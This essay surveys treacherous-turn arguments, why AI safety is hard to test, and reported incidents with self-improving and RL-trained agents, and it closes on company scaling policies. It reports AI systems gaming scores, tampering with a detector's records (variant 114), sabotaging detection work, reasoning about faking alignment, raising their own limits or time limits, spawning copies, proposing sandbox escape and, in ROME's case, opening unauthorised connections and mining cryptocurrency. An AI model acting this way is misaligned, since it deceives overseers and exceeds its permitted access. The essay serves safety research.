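In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined years in which self-driving vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude, from plenty of data, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out. It then begins to pursue its own goals, which Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*.

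He described several ways this could happen. An AI might behave well because it is waiting until nobody can stop it. Another might not mind its makers shutting it down if it expects them to give its successor similar goals. It could even malfunction in a way that leaves the engineers with a reassuring but false theory, so that they trust the next system too much. In the last case, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy starts out without any deceit. It gives useful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. As with the hospital program, the new option scores highest on U.

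An AI that waits for a better chance to take control risks being retrained first. Suppose an attempt would have a 5% chance of success today and a 20% chance next year. If the AI's goals have a 50% chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a 10% chance overall, so it does better to wait. If they have only a 10% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 2% chance, so it does better to try now and will probably fail where people can see it. Frequent retraining may therefore expose some treacherous systems early, but it would not help against an AI that expects its successors to share its goals.

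The philosopher John Danaher discussed Bostrom's book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in 2014. He expected critics to attack some of its reasoning but found the idea of superintelligent AI disturbing if Bostrom was right. He later compared the treacherous turn to a defence of God's goodness. Some believers say that terrible events are no evidence against a good God, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Similarly, someone who believes in the treacherous turn can say that good behaviour is no evidence of a good AI. Danaher worried that people who reason like this may lose their grounds for trusting any evidence.

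Good behaviour in a test is evidence against any flaw that the test would have exposed. If half of all bad systems misbehave during testing and good ones never do, passing lowers a 20% chance that a system is bad to 11%. If only 1% of bad systems would misbehave, passing hardly lowers the chance. Developers therefore need some reason to think that a bad system would have failed.

### Four problems for testers

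Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the difficulty into four parts in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, which he published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He wished that AI safety were like car safety. Engineers can crash a test car, learn roughly what would happen in a real crash, and recall the cars if they turn out to be wrong. He gave four reasons why a good result for an AI may mean less:

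- **The Lance Armstrong problem.** The cyclist seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping so well. If an AI deceives people less often after training, it may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection.
- **The King Lear problem.** Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. An AI may behave well while people can shut it down, and nobody can safely test what it does when they can't.
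- **The lab mice problem.** Researchers who study weak AI are like doctors who can experiment only on mice, because the weak systems may lack the behaviour that matters.
- **The first contact problem.** Even if AI with human-like abilities is safe, people have no experience of anything far more capable than themselves.

Karnofsky compared the King Lear problem to Volkswagen's cars, which turned on their full emission controls only in laboratory tests. He guessed that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and examining the software. An AI that could take over the world has no equivalent of a road test, and people understand its workings much less well than a car's software. Developers also have to allow for models that recognise tests.

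He thought the lab mice problem was temporary, since researchers would be able to study deception directly once AI systems could deceive. In 2022 he was not sure that anyone could train a model to manipulate its supervisors, and he wanted researchers to try while the models were still too weak to do much damage. They have since done so. He feared that by the time human-level AI was available to study, companies might be copying it as fast as they could.

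MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of his essay, argued that one danger did not fit any of the four. In its example, developers do not want an AI to find out that the Earth is round. The AI works out the truth from small hints as it gets better at reasoning, without hiding anything. The developers could prevent this only by making the AI too stupid to invent trigonometry or telescopes. Researchers could demonstrate this kind of learning in weak systems well in advance, but they would still have trouble removing the problem, because the ability that causes it also makes the AI useful.

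### Do weak systems give warning?

Goertzel thought safe behaviour would carry over. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lying soon becomes very complicated. If an AI tried to lie, its first lies would be clumsy and people would catch them. Goertzel's plan to study "artificial toddlers" depended on a similar assumption. AI systems have lied, cheated and manipulated people clumsily enough for researchers to notice.

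An AI can mislead people without ever telling a clumsy lie. Suppose a company trains a program to choose unbiased news stories and rewards it whenever readers label a story unbiased. Readers tend to give that label to stories they agree with, so from the first day the program learns what *looks* unbiased to each reader. It gets better at this gradually, and there is no moment when it begins to deceive. Someone checking for lies would find none, but researchers could still catch the problem by comparing the program's choices with a measure of bias that does not depend on the readers, if they thought to make one.

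Small steps also make the first surprise easier to correct. If a system gains 10,000 options at once, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous, there is a 63% chance that at least one is disastrous. If it gains them in 100 steps of 100, the chance is about 1% at each step and still 63% overall. However, the system that produces the first surprise is then only slightly more capable than one that people could control, so they can probably stop it, find out what went wrong and fix U before the next step. After one large jump, the first surprise might come from a system that nobody can stop.

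This works only if people check the system after each step and the harm is visible when it happens. An AI that waits for a better opportunity could pass every comparison. Developers may also be unable to see which step gives the system a dangerous option. In *A toy model of the treacherous turn*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, describes a simple grid world where an overseer can see when the AI is pointing an arrow at it. He warns that the overseer would have no such obvious sign in a more complicated world, so solutions that work in the toy model may fail in reality.

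Another reply is that a system cannot deliberately hide a flaw until it is clever enough to do so. This is true, and it gives researchers a good reason to examine weak systems closely, even if progress is not gradual and the next system is far stronger. But they can only find flaws that the weak system already has. The hospital program's timetables don't show what it would do with patients' records, even though it isn't hiding anything.

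Testers could give the weak program a fake records system and see whether it deletes the referrals. This is probably the most useful kind of test for the problem of U and V, because it gives the weak program the strong system's options without its power. But the testers have to think of each option first, and the program has to be able to understand it. Testers could easily think of deleting referrals, but they are much less likely to think of everything that a system more intelligent than they are might try.

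Learning from clumsy failures and comparing one version with the next both depend on gradual progress. People need enough time between the first visible failure and the first one they cannot undo. If ability jumped, only the close study of weak systems would still be of some use, and only for flaws those systems already had.

### What happened when researchers trained models to misbehave

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with a security hole and not mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning that they went against human interests. Some said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

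In two further versions of the experiment, the model behaved normally. One trained it on secure code. The other used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause the misbehaviour. The model that misbehaved seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming the people it was helping.

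Testing only a smaller model would have made the training data seem safe. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on the same data, it showed almost no misalignment on the same questions. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters by training it on bad advice instead, including medical advice. Weak models could show the problem, but researchers learned how to produce it in them only after seeing it in a stronger one. Bad behaviour can also depend on the situation. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Without the phrase, fewer than one in 1,000 of its answers were misaligned, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found the model safe.

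Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied a more ordinary cause. Models that learn to program by trial and error sometimes discover how to pass the tests without doing the work, for example by making a program stop early and report success. Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Claude's training that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to them. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, its results on tests for other kinds of bad behaviour became much worse, although nobody had trained it to behave in those ways.

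In one test, Anthropic asked a model that had learned to cheat to help write a program for detecting that kind of cheating. The model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses.

Tests on an earlier version of the same model would not have predicted this, because the bad behaviour appeared only once the model had learned to cheat. Testing the finished model only in conversation would also have been misleading. After Anthropic gave it ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on longer tasks as an agent.

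When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but was 75% to 90% less misaligned elsewhere. This resembles the security class in Betley's experiment, where permission also changed what the model learned. It also counts against Hibbard's hope that understanding people would be enough. The model apparently understood that its developers didn't want it to cheat, and that understanding seems to be part of why the misalignment spread. We can't tell from this experiment how often this happens in normal training, because Anthropic had described the tricks to the model beforehand. But the result supports the hope of learning from weaker systems, since Anthropic found both the problem and a partial remedy in a model that people could still control.

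A system can also become stronger when developers add more agents, even if none of the agents improves. Agents in a team can check each other's work, which could make the team safer than its members. But each agent might instead leave the checking to the others, much as people in a crowd may each assume that somebody else has called an ambulance. Developers would have to test the whole team to discover this, because an agent tested alone has no others to rely on.

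## Have learning and self-modifying programs caused trouble while being tested?

The researchers who trained models on insecure code were looking for bad behaviour. Other teams have encountered it while trying to build something useful, and several have published accounts of it.

Even very weak programs can cause trouble. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Wilke and colleagues in 2001, on small programs that copied themselves with random changes. The researchers wanted to stop the programs from getting faster at copying, so they tested each new variant separately and discarded it if it was faster than its parent. The programs got faster anyway, because some variants detected the test and stopped copying until it was over. The programs could not plan a deception, but the test removed every variant that copied faster than its parent during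 it, so the only fast variants left were those that happened to stop copying when tested.

A learning program can also put real machinery at risk. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues trained one to control the magnetic coils that hold the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists who ran the reactor had thought impossible. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. No engineer would have used the coils that way, so nobody had thought to forbid it. The physicists were afraid the reactor would eventually break and asked the team never to do this again. Riedmiller's team took those coils out of the program's control and retrained it successfully.

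### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It took a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompted GPT-4 for better versions and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code.

To score an improver I, they let it work on n tasks and averaged the results:

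û(I) = [u₁(I(s₁)) + … + uₙ(I(sₙ))] / n

Here s is the starting solution to a task, I(s) is the improver's version of it, and u is the task's score. An improver is therefore better if it improves other programs more. Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed.

With GPT-4, average performance rose over the first few rounds. An improver from the fourth round beat the original on five tasks that were not used to develop it. It scored 75% on one kind of logic puzzle, compared with 21% for the original. With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance fell on average, and only 12% of runs produced a gain of at least 3%.

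The researchers limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring program, but at first they did not strictly enforce these limits. Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. Later versions often left out the written limits for "simplification", and at least one proposed program tried to raise its own limit. The scoring code also had a fault. When one program returned its answers in an unexpected format, the code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%.

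Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a model would propose running code outside the sandbox. They searched the text of 10,000 proposals from each model and found signs of this in 0.42% of GPT-4's and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. The rates were slightly higher when the code included a warning, though the difference could easily be chance. The comments in the code usually gave efficiency as the reason, and none mentioned doing harm.

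A self-improving program may make a great many proposals. If each has an independent 0.42% chance of containing the problem, a run needs only 165 proposals for an even chance that at least one contains it. The figures count what the models wrote, and the paper reports no damage. Zelikman and colleagues argued that it was better to see such problems first with GPT-4 in a simple experiment than with a stronger model in real use. They added that the ways current models disabled the sandbox were easy to detect.

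### The AI Scientist

A year later, researchers from the company Sakana AI and two universities built the AI Scientist, which used language models to carry out whole research projects in machine learning. For each project, it proposed an idea, changed the experiment's code, ran the experiment and wrote a paper. It produced hundreds of papers in a week, and a later version wrote one that passed peer review for a workshop.

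*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that could edit the code that ran its own experiments. Its developers had set a two-hour time limit, but the paper acknowledges that they used only minimal sandboxing. In one run, the system kept starting new copies of its own program until someone stopped them by hand. In another, it saved nearly a terabyte of data. When some experiments took too long, it tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. The damage was a crash and some wasted storage and time. The paper recommends strict sandboxing for anyone who runs the system again.

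The AI Scientist was not very good at programming. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that coding errors it failed to fix kept it from carrying out five of its twelve ideas. Another of its experiments was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one every time. The AI Scientist was evidently able to interfere with its own time limit even though it could not do research reliably.

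In a 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, the developers write that such attempts are "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of ability. They worry more about what a cleverer and more devious agent might do. They also call the original setup a "controlled sandbox", which sounds safer than the minimal sandboxing described in the 2024 paper. People who want to learn from such incidents should probably rely on the earlier description.

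The same collection includes an account from Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found new results in mathematics by writing and scoring programs. FunSearch also found several ways to get a good score without solving the problem, including tampering with the stored answer that the scoring program used for comparison. Novikov thought this kind of cheating was especially likely when people judge a language model's code by running it.

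### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, went further than the Self-Taught Optimizer by letting a complete coding agent rewrite itself. They started with one simple agent, which consisted of a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
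2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and suggests a new feature.
3. **Edit a copy.** The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. **Test it.** The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries more, up to 200 for the most promising agents.
5. **Archive it.** The system keeps any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

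The original Gödel machine needs a proof before each rewrite, but Zhang and colleagues thought such proofs were impossible in practice, so they replaced them with trials. A new search tool, for example, might help one language model and hinder another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

A trial gives much weaker assurance than a proof. If an agent can solve 40% of all such tasks, its score on a random 60 of them has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6 percentage points, so two agents that score 37% and 43% may be equally good. With 200 tasks the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, but a trial of any length measures only the abilities its tasks test. A score also describes only the current agent, whereas a Gödel machine's proof must account for later rewrites. The archive partly makes up for this, because a low-scoring agent kept in it can still have excellent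 descendants. The best agent in the main experiment had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary ones, such as learning to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

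These gains seem real. They are far too large to be luck, and the best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run. When Zhang and colleagues gave this agent a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. Memorised answers later made SWE-bench unreliable, but they can't easily explain the improvement, because both agents used the same language model in each comparison.

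The researchers also ran a version in which the first agent made all the edits, so improvements to later agents could not help produce further ones. Progress soon slowed. This is good evidence that the loop was recursive, meaning that some improvements led to others, but it does not show that the multiplication factor, k, was above 1. The language model stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the procedure for choosing parents.

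Zhang and colleagues took more precautions than the AI Scientist's developers had. They ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and restricted network access. Agents could edit only their own code, and the archive recorded every change. The researchers monitored the changes and found nothing harmful in the main experiments.

The trouble came in a further experiment meant to make the agents more honest. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lot of text to process, it sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. They scored each agent on three tasks, each worth up to two points. An agent earned the first point if a detector found no invented tool use, and could then earn the second by using its tools every time it called the model.

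One variant averaged 1.67 points without cheating, by removing claims about tools from the model's answers when it determined that the tools had not run. Another variant, number 114, scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes, but it had not solved the problem. Against its instructions, it had interfered with the records that the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing no matter what the model invented.

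The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents because they had noticed more cheating when agents could see it. This wasn't enough, because the agent's own code still produced the records. The edit was still in the archive, so the researchers could see exactly what had happened. The experiment caused no harm outside the sandbox. But anyone who chose an agent by its score would have picked number 114, which still made false claims that the detector could no longer catch.

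Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code after H59 inflated its own score. Zhang and colleagues suggested that future systems similarly include a part that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. They were confident that their own experiments were never unsafe, but thought that larger versions could be, without saying at what scale.

### ROME

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed the language model itself, but *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a model that was changing as it was trained. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model that does programming and other computer work as an agent. ROME attempted tasks by running commands in a sandbox, and training made the behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

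The team had given each task its own sandbox and restricted the sandboxes' network access. The company's firewall nevertheless reported many security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach Alibaba's internal network, and others like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular times in different runs, the researchers compared them with their training records. The suspicious traffic always occurred during episodes when ROME was running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the model had started the traffic.

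None of the tasks included or required these actions. In the most serious incident, ROME opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which could have made the model harder to supervise. The mining diverted computing power from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. The team's account does not give the size of the loss or the number of incidents.

The match between the alerts and the logs is strong evidence that ROME's actions caused the traffic. It is much less clear why ROME took those actions. The team calls them side effects of using tools under reinforcement learning, but gives no reason why mining would have earned a higher score. ROME might have been imitating something in its training data, or the actions might have begun as random exploration.

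ROME was capable but not among the strongest models. It scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified when the best models scored about 80%. The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security risks and adding examples of how to complete them safely.

### Agents that lose their caution as they learn

Developers usually test a model's safety before they release it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked whether the results still hold if an agent keeps learning afterwards. They studied agents that changed in four ways: by retraining their own language model, remembering past tasks, making or collecting tools, and rearranging the steps of their work. Nobody was attacking the agents or deliberately teaching them to misbehave.

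All four kinds of change could make an agent less safe. In the memory test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it summarised useful strategies from its earlier work. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%, although the underlying language model had not changed.

The change could also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then received a high rating after refunding a customer who had no good claim to a refund. By round 60 it had learned that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety score collapsed. A test at round 50 would have given no sign of this. By contrast, safety declined gradually when Shao and colleagues let models retrain themselves, so regular tests would have shown the trend.

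Some of the changes looked harmless but made systems less safe. One system learned to write three solutions to each programming problem and combine them into a final answer, which helped with ordinary tasks. When someone asked for malicious code, however, the final step tended to favour the most detailed version, which was often the most harmful. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the tool tests, agents made and reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. For example, one agent made a tool for removing names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records without removing the ages and postcodes that could still identify patients.

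These were planned tests with simulated victims, so they caused no real harm. The fall in refusals is large, though some of the tests were small. One memory test had 40 cases, for which the researchers had written the agents' past experiences by hand.

The remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for a model that had retrained itself raised its score on a safety test from 59.5% to 62.75%.

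### What followed in 2026

Later systems let agents change more. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyperagents* (2026) presents a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. That procedure was one of the fixed parts that limited the earlier system.

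*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attempt to run Hyperagents with several language models whose parameters are public. All of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits, so the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. They also found that Hyperagents had been accidentally revealing the answers to its own tests, and corrected this before their experiments.

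Programs have also continued to cheat in tests. A blog post, *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an agent that had to build a program to solve a problem in a test called the Meta-Agent Challenge. When the agent could not solve the problem, it found a way to obtain the answers and submitted those. The researchers discovered this only when they read the records afterwards. According to the post, stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the Self-Taught Optimizer.

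In April, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement. In its description of the event, ICLR wrote that self-improving systems were moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". The workshop's *Accepted Papers* page (2026) lists 110 papers. A talk in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) was about whether agents can automate post-training, the later stage of training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. An agent that did this well could improve the models themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change.

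Before the workshop began, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine Foom that the event was "unconscionable" and that researchers were treating the subject like an obscure mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that the organisers could have made safety clearer in their plans. But he thought recursive self-improvement was still at an early stage, and he wanted to encourage many different methods. He added that research on its safety would be very welcome.

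Zhuge is right that the published systems are limited, and none has come close to a hard takeoff. But problems are easiest to study at this early stage, so the systems' limits are a better reason to put safety at the centre of such a workshop than to leave it to whoever is interested.

### High ability or careless design?

The cases have different causes, but in each of them people had left out a fairly ordinary safeguard:

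| Case | How people noticed | Harm | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion controller | Physicists saw which coils it used | Strain on the reactor | A rule against straining the machine |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Researchers examined the proposed code | None reported | Limits outside the code it could rewrite |
| AI Scientist | Crashes, full storage and edited code | Wasted time and storage | Strict limits on computing and storage |
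| Darwin Gödel Machine, variant 114 | Researchers examined the edit | None outside the test | Records that the agent could not alter |
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Stolen computing time and a security breach | Firm control of outgoing connections |
| Refund agent | Repeated safety tests | None, because the customers were simulated | A goal other than high ratings |

Most of the trouble came from careless goals and permissions rather than advanced abilities. The AI Scientist could not write reliable code, and Wilke's programs understood nothing. In each case, either a score or form of selection favoured the wrong behaviour, or the program had control over something that was supposed to restrain it.

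The model's ability still mattered. GPT-4 proposed leaving the sandbox 3.5 times as often as GPT-3.5, although some of the difference may have come from its more complicated programs. A model also has to be fairly capable before it can improve an agent, as the failed attempts with Hyperagents showed. But strong models differed in how often they caused trouble. In Shao and colleagues' hand-written memory tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely most often and GPT-5 least often. Careless design seems to give a program opportunities to misbehave, and greater ability seems to let it find more of them and do more with them.

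These cases are encouraging for people who want to learn from weak systems, because the harm was small and researchers usually found its cause. Some researchers have applied the lessons. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving agent for research. The system keeps the scoring program out of the agent's reach, caps spending on each run, and lets people undo any generation of changes. It also holds back for review any change that produces a suspiciously large gain. That review rule would certainly have stopped a program with an accuracy of over 1,000%, and would probably have stopped variant 114. It would be much less likely to catch an agent that cheated its way to many small gains.

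Other teams were slow to learn and made mistakes they could have avoided without any new theory. Zelikman and colleagues showed in 2023 that programs would drop limits they could rewrite, yet in 2024 the AI Scientist could still edit its own time limit. In 2026, Hyperagents was giving away its own test answers.

The published cases include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Most of it was clumsy, and some of it crashed the program or filled a disk. Nobody knows how many agents have gained a few points by cheating while the rest of their work looked normal. Alibaba's team measured ROME's progress throughout its training, but the first warning came from the company's firewall.

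## How do developers and governments decide whether a run may go ahead?

A firewall sends an alert only after a program has started to misbehave. To stop a run sooner, people have to decide beforehand what they will measure and what result will make them stop.

### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky proposed an early rule of this kind in 2001. His overnight alarm shuts down a self-improving program after 50,000 improvements in a day. He also described a more flexible version, which counts the improvements since a programmer last reviewed the program.

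Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. Each evening a programmer presses a button to confirm that the program still looks all right, which resets the count. If nobody presses the button, the program sends a first warning at 10,000 improvements. At 50,000 it stops trying to improve itself but keeps running so that the programmers can examine it. Some ordinary learning may continue and add to the count, so at 51,000 the program saves its state and shuts down. The whole team could take a two-week holiday and trigger only the first warning.

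At the normal pace, forty days pass between the first warning and the stop at 50,000. If the total began to double every hour, the programmers would have about two hours and twenty minutes instead of forty days. The program would then go from 50,000 to 51,000 in less than two minutes, so both stops have to be automatic.

Like the overnight alarm, this counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of better improvements rather than more of them, or one that happened very early. A program that can rewrite its own code might also remove the counter, perhaps by accident if it mistook the unexplained code for a bug. A more intelligent program might notice that something kept switching off its self-improvement and try to fix it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to give such an AI a reason to stop that followed from its own goals, namely that changing too much without guidance could make it harmful. An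 ordinary shutdown command at 51,050 would be the backup if the AI carried on anyway.

Stopping is meant to let safety work catch up, since a project could reach the level at which a hard takeoff becomes possible with that work half finished. Yudkowsky thought slow progress towards AI made this worse in one respect, because people would have faster computers by the time they succeeded, so a takeoff could start from a less intelligent program and go faster. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" while a project held its AI back at the level where a hard takeoff was possible.

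The number 50,000 is arbitrary, since it is just fifty days of normal work. An arbitrary alarm can still be useful if false alarms take little effort to clear, and Yudkowsky expected nearly all of them to be false. A programmer only has to come in, look at the program and press the button. An arbitrary number is much harder to defend to a company that would have to halt a very expensive training run.

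### Tests at every fourfold increase in compute

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic described its levels of AI ability, and the safeguards each required, as if-then rules. It took the idea of levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic was writing rules for AI that nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it", whereas the laboratories wrote their strictest rules for germs that already existed.

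Anthropic tracked its progress by *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and further training. A model might still pass the dangerous level between two tests, so the company aimed for tests that would give a warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

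If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D, the warning comes at D/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches D/6 and finds nothing. The next test comes at four times that amount, or two-thirds of D. Effective compute can then grow only 1.5-fold before the model becomes dangerous. If a training run at a steady speed would reach D on day 90, this test happens on day 60, leaving the testers a month to get their results while training continues.

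If the guess about D is wrong by a factor of two, the margin disappears and the model becomes dangerous on day 45, about two weeks before the test. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

The company tried to allow for this by setting a low threshold for warnings. One set of tests checked whether a model could gather resources and avoid shutdown without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks counted as a warning. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt should pass about 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so it would usually set off the warning.

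Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a warning came before the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the model's parameters, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause.

### Why Anthropic loosened its rules

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval but allowed six months between tests instead of three, because the three-month schedule had forced its teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them.

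The longer wait could let improvements exceed the old worst-case margin, which was a factor of 1.5 in effective compute. If better tools and further training are worth a tripling of effective compute each year, the gain is about 1.3 times after three months but about 1.7 times after six. Anthropic was right that its buffer had little basis, but it replaced the buffer with informal estimates, which are easier to adjust when a deadline is near.

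Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It now argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

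Anthropic still makes two promises to delay. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is probably when the temptation to take risks is greatest. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

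Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Competition is a serious argument against keeping a promise to pause, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Such a promise is most valuable to outsiders when it is hard for the company to keep.

### The rules on AI that speeds up AI research

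All three leading American developers have rules about AI that does AI research. In December 2026, Anthropic still listed the version that took effect in July as current. OpenAI's rules are in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's are in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | What triggers the rule | What the company should do | When the rule applies |
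|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Publish its reasoning about the risks, with outside review if it withholds important parts | Internal use and public release |
| OpenAI, "high" level | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Protect the model with stronger security | Mainly before release |
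| OpenAI, "critical" level | AI fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until it has defined good enough safeguards | During development |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up progress, or could automate any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Strengthen security and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Public release and large-scale internal use |

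OpenAI's critical level comes closest to the original idea of a stopping rule. But a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months is a late signal, because a company that waited for it would already have made years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition can weaken its rules too.

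Whether a rule covers internal use matters a great deal, because a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, perhaps months before customers see it. Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if the company decides that the model poses much greater risks than those already reported. That includes any model it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses such risks, so the public may learn of them after the work has begun. The company also reviews models before using them internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes this review and the company's sandboxing during training, and lists among its limitations that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

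None of these rules requires a company to get outside permission before it starts a training run. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

### Anthropic crosses its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has proved hard to apply. It refers to "doubling the pace" of progress, which means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

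In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if progress stays steady or slows, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. This is reasonable, because the company wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend may continue without accelerating. But it means AI could take over most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as the work got harder as fast as AI sped it up. People would then depend heavily on AI for the research meant to keep it safe.

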